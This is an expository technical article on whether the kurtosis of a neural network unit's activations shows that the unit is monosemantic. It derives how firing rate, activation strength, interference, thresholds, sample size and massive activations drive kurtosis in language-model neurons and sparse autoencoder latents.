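# Kurtosis as a measure of how spiky a feature is, and whether it shows that a unit has one meaning

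## What units, features and kurtosis are

Kurtosis is a statistic that grows when a few values in a collection lie far from the rest. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1905 to describe the shape of a distribution. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, now compute it on the numbers that a network's internal parts produce, and some take a high value as a sign that the part stands for one thing. For example, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) proposes a form of kurtosis as a signal that a direction inside a language model carries a single meaning. Whether this inference is sound depends on what kurtosis measures and on what counts as a part having one meaning.

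### Units and their activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a series of vectors, layer by layer. Some of these vectors are inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. Each entry in such a vector is a neuron, and its value at a given token is its activation. Projecting each token's vector onto a direction in the vector space also gives one number per token. A unit is anything inside a network that yields one number per input, so neurons and directions are both units. Recording one unit while the model reads a million tokens produces a list of a million numbers.

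*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an ideal unit: a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing the activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. The neuron is the unit, and the feature is the property of the input that the model represents, here the presence of "blue". Units and features need separate names because they often don't match one to one.

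A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one kind of event in the input, such as a closing bracket or a scientific citation, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds. Polysemantic neurons are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

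### Superposition

One proposed cause of such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network gives each of several thousand features its own direction, some of those directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that this overlap causes interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up other features present in the same input.

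The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one dimension. Feature A pushes a number up and feature B pushes it down, so the number stores A minus B. Keeping only the positive part recovers A, and keeping only the negative part recovers B. This fails only when an input contains both features. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear on one in ten thousand. A purely linear readout cannot discard the wrong sign, and Shi and colleagues note that it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features become. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare and the readout is nonlinear, and researchers who accept the superposition hypothesis expect most features to be rare.

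Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. If features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neuron axes, each neuron mixes several of them. Bricken and colleagues describe another way this can happen, using a hypothetical model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model assigns full probability to the correct token on a quarter of inputs and splits it evenly among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training thus favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition.

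### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull such mixtures apart. It takes in one activation vector x from the model and rebuilds it in two steps. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the encoder, with the symbols slightly simplified, as

f = σ(W x + b)

and the decoder as

x̂ = D f + c.

The vector f has far more entries than x, and each entry is the activation of one latent, which is a unit in the SAE's hidden layer. The function σ sets low values to zero, so each activation is either zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each column of the matrix D by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty limits the activity in f. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the activations, while McDougall and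 colleagues, at Google, penalised the number of active latents directly.

Their SAEs, trained on the Gemma 3 language models, have between about 16,000 and one million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active on any one token. A unit's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. With 100 latents active out of 16,000, the average firing rate is about 0.6 per cent; with 150 out of a million, it is 0.015 per cent. The training procedure therefore makes latents fire rarely, whatever they respond to.

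McDougall and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the language model supposedly represents. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every latent corresponds to exactly one feature. Some latents do come close, such as one that Bricken and colleagues examined, which fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in their data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation exceeds 5. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

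Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that 18 to 36 per cent of SAE latents blend different senses of a word, such as "bank" as a lender and as a riverside. Whether such a latent counts as polysemantic depends on whether we define the event it responds to as the word or the meaning. Monosemanticity always depends on what we count as one kind of thing, and it comes in degrees, as the Arabic latent also illustrates.

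### The definition of kurtosis

Take the list of one unit's activations over N inputs. Let m be their mean and s their standard deviation, and standardise each activation x:

z = (x − m) / s.

So z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Kurtosis is the mean of z⁴ over the list, and excess kurtosis is that mean minus 3:

excess kurtosis = mean(z⁴) − 3.

Standardising removes the mean and the scale, so adding a constant to every activation or doubling them all doesn't change the result. The 3 is the kurtosis of a Gaussian (a bell curve), so a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0.

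Not everyone subtracts 3. NIST's *KURTOSIS*, a manual page for statistical software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists one command that subtracts 3 and another that does not. Vidmar and Vratanar point out in *Severe problems with kurtosis* (2025) that Microsoft Excel's KURT function returns the excess. A reported "kurtosis of 3" may therefore describe a Gaussian or a distribution with much heavier tails.

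Some reference values:

| Distribution | Mean of z⁴ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely values | 1 | −2 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0 |
| Laplace | 6 | 3 |

A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3 and a mean fourth power of 1/5, so its kurtosis is 1/5 divided by the square of 1/3, or 1.8. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back. Far from the mean, its density falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian's, so it produces more extreme values.

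Excess kurtosis is never below −2, but it has no upper limit. The lower limit exists because the mean of z² is 1 by construction, and the mean of z⁴ cannot be smaller than the square of that. Vidmar and Vratanar therefore interpret kurtosis as the spread of z² around 1. A distribution with two equally likely values has the minimum kurtosis because both values lie exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so z² is always 1.

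These are all values of activation kurtosis, which describes one unit over many inputs. Kurtosis measures something different when researchers compute it across the coordinates of a single activation vector, or across the scores that a weight vector gives to the words in a vocabulary.

### Tails and peaks

Curves with high kurtosis have longer tails than the normal curve, but textbooks long described kurtosis as a measure of how peaked a distribution is, and some teachers still do. Pearson himself wrote of "flat-toppedness". The statistician William Gosset, writing as Student, correctly described the tails in 1927, but he illustrated the point with drawings of a platypus and kangaroos, which Vidmar and Vratanar suspect helped to spread the confusion. By 1970 at the latest, statisticians were disputing in print that kurtosis measures peakedness. Many pictures online still show a narrow and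 a wide normal curve as examples of high and low kurtosis, though both have an excess kurtosis of exactly 0.

Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that the "only unambiguous interpretation" of kurtosis "is in terms of tail extremity". It reflects outliers in a sample, or the tendency of a distribution to produce them, because each value's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is raised to the fourth power. A value half a standard deviation from the mean contributes 0.06 to the sum, a value at two standard deviations contributes 16, and a value at ten contributes 10,000. Westfall shows that values within one standard deviation of the mean usually contribute only a small part of the total. For a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3, about 68 per cent of values fall in that range, and they contribute about 0.11 of the 3.

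A distribution can also have a sharp peak without heavy tails, or heavy tails without a sharp peak. A density proportional to 1/√|x| between −1 and 1 rises to infinity at zero, yet its excess kurtosis is about −0.22 because it has no values outside that interval. A uniform distribution on the same interval has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Replacing one value in a thousand with either 10 or −10 raises the excess kurtosis to about 51, even though the top stays flat.

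The histogram of a rarely active unit in a neural network has both a tall bar at zero and a few values far to the right. Kurtosis responds to the far values, though the word "spiky" might suggest the bar. Because the two appear together, it is easy to repeat the old mistake of thinking that kurtosis measures the peak.

### A unit that fires ten times in a thousand

Suppose a unit equals 1 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the other 990. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so its standard deviation is about 0.0995.

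On a silent input, z = (0 − 0.01) / 0.0995, or about −0.1, and z⁴ is about 0.0001. On an input where the unit fires, z = (1 − 0.01) / 0.0995, or about 9.95, and z⁴ is 9,801. The ten firings together add 98,010 to the sum, and the 990 silent inputs add about 0.1, roughly a millionth of the total. Dividing the sum by 1,000 gives a kurtosis of 98.01, and subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of about 95.

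The zeros matter indirectly, because they hold down the mean and the standard deviation, which puts a value of 1 almost ten standard deviations above the mean. If the unit had equalled 1 on 500 of the inputs, every z would have been 1 or −1 and the excess would have been −2. When a unit always fires at the same height, its kurtosis depends only on how often it fires, so a unit that jumped to 50 on the same ten inputs would also have an excess of 95.

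How spiky a unit is, whether measured by kurtosis or in another way, depends only on its list of activations, not on the inputs that produced them. The ten firings might all fall on closing brackets, or four might fall on citations, three on Korean text and three on HTTP requests. In both cases the list holds ten ones and 990 zeros, and the excess kurtosis is 95. To find out whether the spikes share a cause, someone has to look at the texts where they occurred. It takes experiments on trained networks to establish whether high kurtosis tends to go with a single cause.

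## Why a unit that fires rarely has high kurtosis

The unit that equalled 1 on ten of a thousand inputs had an excess kurtosis of 95 because it fired so rarely. Repeating the calculation for a general firing rate p gives an exact formula for units that are either on or off. Real units also fire at varying strengths and pick up interference, and both can change the kurtosis greatly.

### The firing-rate formula

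Let a unit equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, so it lies 1 − p above the mean when it fires and p below the mean when it is silent. Its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The average fourth power of its distance from the mean is

p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)[(1 − p)³ + p³] = p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)].

Dividing this by the square of the variance gives a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. Subtracting another 3 gives

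excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

| Firing rate p | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 |
| 0.21 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 995 |

For small p the formula is approximately 1/p − 5, so halving the firing rate of a rare unit roughly doubles its kurtosis. The formula is also symmetric, so a unit that is on for 99 per cent of inputs scores 95, the same as one that is on for 1 per cent, because the few inputs that leave it off are the outliers. A unit that is on for about a fifth of inputs has the same excess kurtosis as a Gaussian, even though its histogram has only two bars.

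Kurtosis changes most at low firing rates. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 7 to the kurtosis, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 900. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures on artificial data and found that on lists of zeros and ones, kurtosis barely changed until the lists were quite sparse.

Kurtosis also depends on how rare the pulses are in a vibration signal. *Definition and Quantification of Shock/Impact/Transient Vibrations* (Johannisson and Lindell, 2022) tests the excess kurtosis of the squared acceleration as one candidate measure for distinguishing the shocks of a tool such as an impact wrench from steady vibration. It was −1.5 for a steady oscillation and 35.6 for a train of short pulses a tenth of a second apart. For pulses of the same shape a hundredth of a second apart, it fell to −0.23.

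How often a unit in a network fires depends partly on the text. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used. A perfect on-off detector of Arabic script would have an excess kurtosis of about 764 on that data and −2 on a collection in which half the tokens were Arabic, even though it would respond only to Arabic script in both.

Adding latents to an SAE without letting more of them fire on each token also raises kurtosis, because it lowers the average firing rate. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 with 32 active latents per token, including one with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072. An on-off latent firing at the average rate would have an excess kurtosis of about 1,020 in the smaller SAE and 4,090 in the larger. *A Testable Theory of Atomic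 Features* (2026) reports that wider SAEs have a longer tail of rarely active latents, and attributes part of the growth to the cap on how many latents can be active at once. Differences in kurtosis between latents from SAEs of different widths are therefore largely due to the widths.

Firing rates also differ widely within one SAE. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes 205 hand-picked latents from public SAEs for the Gemma and Llama language models, left out latents that fired more than 2 per cent of the time or less than 0.001 per cent. The formula gives a kurtosis of 45 at the upper limit and about 100,000 at the lower, though a sample of ordinary size has too few firings to estimate the second figure well. The benchmark sorts the rest into bands by firing rate. Its hypothetical examples include a semicolon detector in the low band (below 0.1 per cent for Gemma) and a full-stop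 detector in the medium band (0.1 to 0.5 per cent). If both were on-off units, the semicolon detector would score above 995 and the full-stop detector between 195 and 995. Each detector responds to only one thing, so the difference would reflect how often writers use each mark.

### When the strength of firing varies

Few real units fire at a constant height. Suppose a unit is silent with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a positive value A, its strength, which varies from one firing to the next. Write E[A²] and E[A⁴] for the average second and fourth powers of the strength over the firings alone. When p is small, the mean is so close to zero that the variance is almost exactly p·E[A²] and the average fourth power of the deviations is almost exactly p·E[A⁴]. Dividing the second by the square of the first gives

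kurtosis ≈ E[A⁴] / (p·E[A²]²).

This is 1/p times a strength factor, E[A⁴]/E[A²]², which depends only on the shape of the strength distribution. In the table below, a half-normal strength is the absolute value of a Gaussian, and an exponential strength is usually small but sometimes several times its average. The last column is calculated from the exact moments, not the approximation.

| Strength of firing | E[A²] | E[A⁴] | Strength factor | Excess kurtosis at p = 0.01 |
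|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1.8 | 175 |
| Half-normal | 1 | 3 | 3 | 296 |
| Exponential | 2 | 24 | 6 | 597 |

All four units fire on one input in a hundred, yet the last has about six times the kurtosis of the first. The factors 1, 1.8, 3 and 6 are the kurtosis of, respectively, a distribution with two equally likely values, a uniform distribution, a Gaussian and a Laplace. They match because giving each strength a random sign turns a constant into two equally likely values, a half-normal into a Gaussian and an exponential into a Laplace, without changing the second and fourth powers.

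A spike-and-slab distribution is exactly zero with some probability and spread out otherwise. In *Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, Griffin and Hoff (2017) use kurtosis to test whether regression coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, and they note that the kurtosis of a spike and slab depends on its sparsity rate whenever the slab has mean zero. In that case the approximation above becomes exact, and kurtosis equals the slab's own kurtosis divided by p. A Gaussian slab that is active half the time therefore has a kurtosis of 3/0.5 = 6, the same as a Laplace distribution, which is almost never exactly zero. We can't tell from kurtosis alone how much of it comes from rare firing and how much from uneven strength.

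Gao and colleagues often found that activation strengths in trained SAEs had distributions with more than one peak, especially in early layers. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 in different ways, they repeatedly found a latent that marks the first token of a passage. It was active on about 30 per cent of tokens, but its large values, most often between 14.6 and 14.8, always fell on the first token. Its values at later tokens were much smaller and looked uninterpretable, and they conjecture that these small values are interference.

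The passages were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up about 1.6 per cent of the data. Suppose the latent fires on 30 per cent of tokens, with a value of 14.7 on first tokens and 1 on the others. Its excess kurtosis would be about 52, whereas an on-off unit with the same firing rate has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. If the latent fired only on first tokens, the figure would be about 59, so the weak firings have little effect even though they make up about 95 per cent of the total. Kurtosis therefore depends more on how often a unit fires strongly than on how often it is above zero.

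*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a synthetic benchmark, shows how widely kurtosis can vary because of firing rates alone. It generates activation vectors by adding up 16,384 known feature directions. Each feature fires with its own probability, from 0.0005 to 0.4 before adjustments, at a strength that follows a Gaussian cut off at zero. The average strengths lie between 4 and 5 and the typical spread is about 0.5, so the strength factor is about 1.05, close to that of an on-off unit. The benchmark also makes some features depend on others, which changes their rates and strengths. A unit that perfectly read out a single feature would be monosemantic by construction, but its excess kurtosis would be below −1.5 for the most common feature and above 2,000 for the rarest.

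### Interference

Let X be the part of a raw projection that comes from the feature of interest and N the interference, both measured from their means. Assume for now that N is Gaussian and independent of X. Let V be the variance of X and U the variance of N. When we expand the fourth power of X + N, the terms with an odd power of N average to zero, and since a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3,

mean((X + N)⁴) = mean(X⁴) + 6VU + 3U².

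A Gaussian with the same total variance would have an average fourth power of 3(V + U)², which is 3V² + 6VU + 3U². The difference between the two is mean(X⁴) − 3V², and the interference has dropped out of it. It remains in the denominator, because we still have to divide by the square of the total variance. If f = V/(V + U) is the fraction of the variance that the feature supplies, then

excess kurtosis of X + N = f² × excess kurtosis of X.

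An on-off feature that fires on one in a thousand inputs has an excess kurtosis of 995 by itself. If it supplies half the variance of a projection, the projection's excess kurtosis is 249. This falls to about 10 if the feature supplies a tenth of the variance, and to 0.1 if it supplies a hundredth, which is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian.

A feature can be easy to detect even when f is low. At f = 0.1 the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.095, so a firing of height 1 is more than ten standard deviations high. A threshold of 0.5 would separate firings from silence almost without error. The feature supplies little of the variance because it fires so rarely.

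Rare firing therefore raises the kurtosis of the feature's own part of a raw projection but lowers that part's share of the variance. In the next table, only the firing rate varies, and the height of each firing stays at ten standard deviations of the interference.

| Firing rate p | Excess kurtosis without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 995 | 8.2 |
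| 0.0001 | 9,995 | 1.0 |

With interference, kurtosis rises as the feature becomes rarer, peaks near a firing rate of one in a hundred, and then falls. The peak comes roughly where the feature and the interference contribute equal variance. So the rarest features don't necessarily have the highest kurtosis among raw projections, even when every firing is clear.

The formula assumes that the feature of interest is independent of the others. It fails if other features tend to appear with that feature, because their contributions then fall on the same inputs. It also doesn't cover a projection in which a few other sparse features supply most of the remaining variance. This case matters for methods that search for features by maximising kurtosis.

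### Before and after a threshold

SAE latents usually have far higher kurtosis than raw projections because their activation function removes most of the interference. For example, if a feature fires once in a thousand inputs and supplies a tenth of a projection's variance, the projection has an excess kurtosis of about 10. Setting every value below 0.5 to zero raises the excess kurtosis to about 1,030, although the direction, the inputs and the event that the unit detects are unchanged.

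Thresholds can also make a unit easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues used the TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. They found that randomly chosen examples that activate a latent were then more monosemantic, which they attribute to the removal of small activations. Since thresholds can raise both kurtosis and interpretability, they could explain part of any link between the two among latents.

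But a threshold also produces high kurtosis when there is no feature. A ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, raises the excess kurtosis of pure Gaussian noise from 0 to 2.4. Setting everything below three standard deviations to zero raises it to about 760, because only one value in 740 stays nonzero. Subtracting three standard deviations first and then applying the ReLU, as an encoder with a negative bias does, raises it to about 3,600. After the subtraction, the remaining values start from zero and have a roughly exponential spread, so the strength factor is much larger. Other nonlinear functions also raise kurtosis. Johannisson and Lindell give a figure of about 12 for squared Gaussian noise.

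Kurtosis values from before and after an activation function are therefore not comparable, even for the same unit. If SAE latents have a hundred times the kurtosis of raw directions, most of the difference comes from the activation function's threshold. A fairer comparison would measure both before the activation function, or would apply a threshold to the raw directions that gives them the same firing rate as the latents.

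### Whether interference is Gaussian

The usual argument that interference is Gaussian relies on the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent contributions is close to Gaussian if none of them dominates. Interference is such a sum if many other features each independently add a little to the projection. The number of features needed follows from a general rule for sums of independent parts. The excess kurtosis of the sum is found by multiplying each part's excess kurtosis by the square of its share of the variance, then adding the results. The result for interference is the special case with two parts, one of which has an excess kurtosis of zero.

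Suppose the interference comes from many rare on-off features with equal strength and equal overlap with the direction. Feature i has a firing rate pᵢ, and S is the sum of all the firing rates, which is also the average number of features active at once. Feature i's share of the variance is about pᵢ/S and its excess kurtosis is about 1/pᵢ, so it contributes (pᵢ/S)²/pᵢ = pᵢ/S² to the total excess kurtosis. Summing over all features gives 1/S. If the overlaps vary as they would for a random direction, the result is about 3/S. The excess kurtosis therefore depends on how many features are active at once, and the interference in a model with millions of features is no closer to Gaussian if only a few are active on any input. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 34 features are active on average. If the features are independent, a random direction has an excess kurtosis of about 0.09,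 which is low enough that the Gaussian assumption causes little error.

*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Representation*, a 2010 signal processing paper on recovering sparse signals, offers some support. Its recovery method treats the noise and the contributions of other components as one Gaussian term. Simulations tested this assumption by measuring the term's kurtosis, which was small after a few iterations.

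Activations in language models seem to fit the conditions of the central limit theorem less well. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) examined 2,000 activation vectors and found about 21 active latents in each. The strongest accounted for about 49 per cent of the total size of the latent activations, and the second strongest for only about 10 per cent. With one term that large, less averaging takes place than the number of active latents suggests. The latents active together also tended to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, where 0 would mean right angles. Neither finding proves that projections have heavy tails, because different latents may dominate on different inputs, but the central limit theorem alone does not rule heavy tails out.

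Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured the tails directly in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* to find out why some SAEs contain many dead latents, which never fire on any input. Before training, a latent's encoder direction is random, so the value that enters its activation function is a random projection. This value is the sum of a constant, which comes from the average activation vector, and a part that varies with the input. If the constant is negative enough, no input can bring the total above zero, and the latent is dead from the start.

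The prediction of how many latents die this way assumes that the varying part is Gaussian. The largest of 100,000 Gaussian values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a latent should be dead if its constant is more than about 4.3 standard deviations below zero. The predicted share of dead latents depends only on γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the observed share of dead latents.

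The Gaussian formula predicted too many dead latents in some layers, most visibly in two protein models, ESM3 and ESM2-650M, because the projections had heavy tails. In layer 8 of ESM3, a random projection had an excess kurtosis of about 0 and a largest value of 4.5 standard deviations, which is close to what the Gaussian assumption requires. In layer 29, the excess kurtosis was 1.11 and the largest value was 8.3 standard deviations. That largest value was typical of the layer, since the median across 5,000 random directions was 8.0. Inputs that far from the mean activated latents that the formula had counted as dead.

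An excess kurtosis of 1.11 is small compared with the values for SAE latents, but it occurs alongside events that a Gaussian would practically never produce. A single value at 8.3 standard deviations among 100,000 adds only 0.05 to the kurtosis, so a projection can contain a few extreme and possibly meaningful events and still have low kurtosis.

Simon and colleagues also found a way to identify such layers that takes little compute. They computed the kurtosis of each dimension of the activation vectors across inputs, which is activation kurtosis with each coordinate treated as a unit. It predicted the kurtosis of random projections with a correlation of 0.97. Most layers in their collection stayed below about 0.3, where the Gaussian formula works well. In ESM3 the values peaked at about 1.4 in the middle layers, and in ESM2-650M they exceeded 3 in the first two layers. They closely examined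 only protein models, so the size of the effect in any particular language model still has to be measured.

The general rule for sums shows how to allow for interference with tails of its own:

excess kurtosis of X + N = f² × excess of X + (1 − f)² × excess of N.

If a feature fires once in a thousand inputs and supplies a tenth of the variance, interference with an excess kurtosis of 1.11 raises the total only from about 10 to 10.9. If the feature supplies a hundredth of the variance, the total rises from 0.1 to about 1.2, nearly all of it from the interference. A random direction in layer 29 of ESM3 has a higher excess kurtosis than a direction in a Gaussian layer would have if this feature supplied 3 per cent of the direction's variance, which is 0.9. Anyone interpreting the kurtosis of a raw projection therefore needs to compare it with that of random directions in the same layer, since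 zero is the right baseline only where the interference is Gaussian.

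## How kurtosis is estimated, and other measures of sparsity

The formulas so far describe the whole distribution of a unit's activations, but researchers have only a sample. If a unit fires rarely, its estimated kurtosis can depend more on the sample size than on the unit. The estimate also depends on which tokens researchers include and how they scale the activations.

### A single firing

Suppose a unit fires once in n inputs. Its firing rate in the sample is 1/n, and the on-off formula gives an excess kurtosis of

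n − 5 + 1/(n − 1).

In a sample of a million tokens, one stray activation of any strength therefore produces an excess kurtosis of 999,995.

No list of n numbers can have a higher kurtosis, as Cox (2010) explains in *The limits of sample skewness and kurtosis*. A list reaches this limit when all but one of its values are equal. Pearson mentioned the limit in 1916 but dismissed it as having no practical importance. The bias-corrected formula behind Excel's KURT function also depends on n, and returns exactly n for a single firing. Raw projections can have extreme values in both directions, which lowers the limit. Sharma and Bhandari (2013) prove in *Skewness, kurtosis and Newton's inequality* that kurtosis cannot exceed n/2 if the skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is zero. A list with one 10, one −10 and zeros elsewhere reaches that limit.

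The limit also makes small samples understate heavy tails. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values from a lognormal distribution with a true kurtosis of 114. The kurtosis of a sample of 50 cannot exceed about 48, and the average estimate was 11.8. The same problem affects a unit that fires on one token in ten million. A million-token sample usually contains no firing, so its variance is zero and its kurtosis is undefined. If the sample contains one firing, the estimate is a million, a tenth of the true value.

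### The number of firings

Now suppose that a rare unit fires k times in n inputs, with varying strengths a. The earlier approximation then becomes

kurtosis ≈ n · Σa⁴ / (Σa²)²,

where the sums run over the firings. If all the firings are equally strong, this equals n/k. If one is far stronger than the rest, it approaches n, as if the others had never happened. Dividing n by the kurtosis therefore gives an effective number of firings, somewhere between 1 and k.

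Nearly all the random error in the estimate comes from the firings. For a unit that always fires at the same height, the relative error after k firings is about 1/√k, or 10 per cent with 100 firings. Uneven strengths increase the error. If they are exponentially distributed, the usual approximation for the error of a ratio gives about 5.8/√k, so an error of 10 per cent takes some 3,400 firings. Collecting that many takes 340,000 tokens if the unit fires on one token in a hundred, and 34 million if it fires on one in 10,000. These figures assume independent firings, but Arabic script comes in long runs, so a thousand firings on it in one document give a much less precise estimate than a thousand in separate documents.

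For very rare units, kurtosis estimates from corpora of different sizes are not comparable. For example, an on-off unit that fires once per million tokens has an excess kurtosis of 9,995 in a sample of 10,000 tokens that happens to include one firing, but about a million in a sample of 100 million tokens. Rankings within one corpus are also unreliable, because every unit that fired exactly once ties for first place, ahead of all the units that fired more often and so provide more evidence.

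Kurtosis also depends heavily on single values in financial data. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), one observation accounts for more than 80 per cent of the kurtosis in 50 years of data on the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. In the series that *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) analysed, removing the largest fall lowered the kurtosis from 21.51 to 15.37.

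*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends tracking the largest term's share of the sum as the sample grows. For kurtosis, this share is the largest z⁴ divided by the sum of all the z⁴ values. If the estimate is converging, the share should shrink towards zero. For some heavy-tailed distributions it never does, because the fourth moment is infinite. *An Empirical Study of the Behaviour of the Sample Kurtosis* (2018) found that in such cases the expected sample kurtosis grows in proportion to the sample size. A network unit has a finite kurtosis on any fixed corpus, but if the estimate still doubles whenever the number of tokens doubles, the sample is too small.

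### Unusual tokens and scaling

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few token positions, often including the first. They can account for most of a layer's variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B lies along a single direction. Leaving out the first position reduces that direction's share to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 per cent, so leaving out the first position does not work for every model.

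In a simple example, tokens' values along a direction are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, except that being first in a passage adds 100. The excess kurtosis is then about 840 for passages of 1,024 tokens, about 58 for passages of 64 tokens, and 0 if the first tokens are excluded. The large values also reduce how much other firings contribute to kurtosis. In the longer passages they raise the standard deviation to 3.3, so an ordinary firing of height 10 adds less than 100 to the sum of z⁴ instead of about 10,000.

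The result sometimes depends on whether the input begins with a special start-of-text token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input included this token. In three Gemma 3 models, the massive activations still appeared without it but were much smaller. Omitting the token also made all the Gemma models worse at predicting text. It is therefore safer to keep the token in the input and leave its activations out of the calculation.

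Another remedy is row normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length. Liu and Han (2026) use it in *ICA Lens* before searching for non-Gaussian directions, because the search was often slow or unstable on raw activations. On a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, the search met its strict convergence test in 8 of 12 layers with normalisation and in 2 without it.

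After normalisation, a token whose vector is a hundred times longer than usual has no more weight than any other. This removes the outlier from most directions, but not from those close to the token's own. Suppose that ordinary tokens point evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, so that their normalised projections have a standard deviation of about 0.036. A massive token's projection onto a random direction is typically about that size too, but its projection onto its own direction is 1, almost 28 standard deviations from zero. Normalisation also discards any information in the vectors' lengths, so Liu and Han's kurtosis values, which come from normalised activations, are not comparable with values from raw ones.

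### Kurtosis without the zeros

Kurtosis can also be computed from only a unit's non-zero activations, about their own mean. This gives a different quantity, which is high if a few firings are much stronger than the rest and doesn't depend on how often the unit fires. The excess kurtosis is −1.2 for uniform strengths, 0.87 for half-normal strengths and 6 for exponential strengths. If every firing has the same strength, the kurtosis is undefined.

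The two versions can give very different values. In the synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a perfect detector of the rarest feature has an excess kurtosis above 2,000 with the zeros and about 0 without them. For the first-token latent that Gao and colleagues found, the earlier estimate of 52 falls to about 14 without the zeros. A published figure is hard to interpret unless readers know which version it is. Neurons with smooth activation functions such as GELU are almost never exactly zero, so for them the version without zeros depends on where the researcher sets the threshold for firing.

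### Kurtosis in machine monitoring

Engineers compute kurtosis on vibration signals to find damaged bearings and gears, since a local defect produces a short impulse each time another part strikes it. Grzesiek, Witulska and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic framework for the identification and statistical quantification of impulsivity*, tested how well kurtosis and other statistics detect impulses. They simulated signals of 25,000 values, added up to 25 impulses at random times, and measured how often a signal with impulses scored higher than one without. Against steady Gaussian noise, the signal with impulses had the higher kurtosis 98.8 per cent of the time on average, and the higher standard deviation 86.6 per cent of the time. When the background also contained regular bursts, the figure for kurtosis fell to 79.6 per cent, below the 84.0 per cent for skewness.

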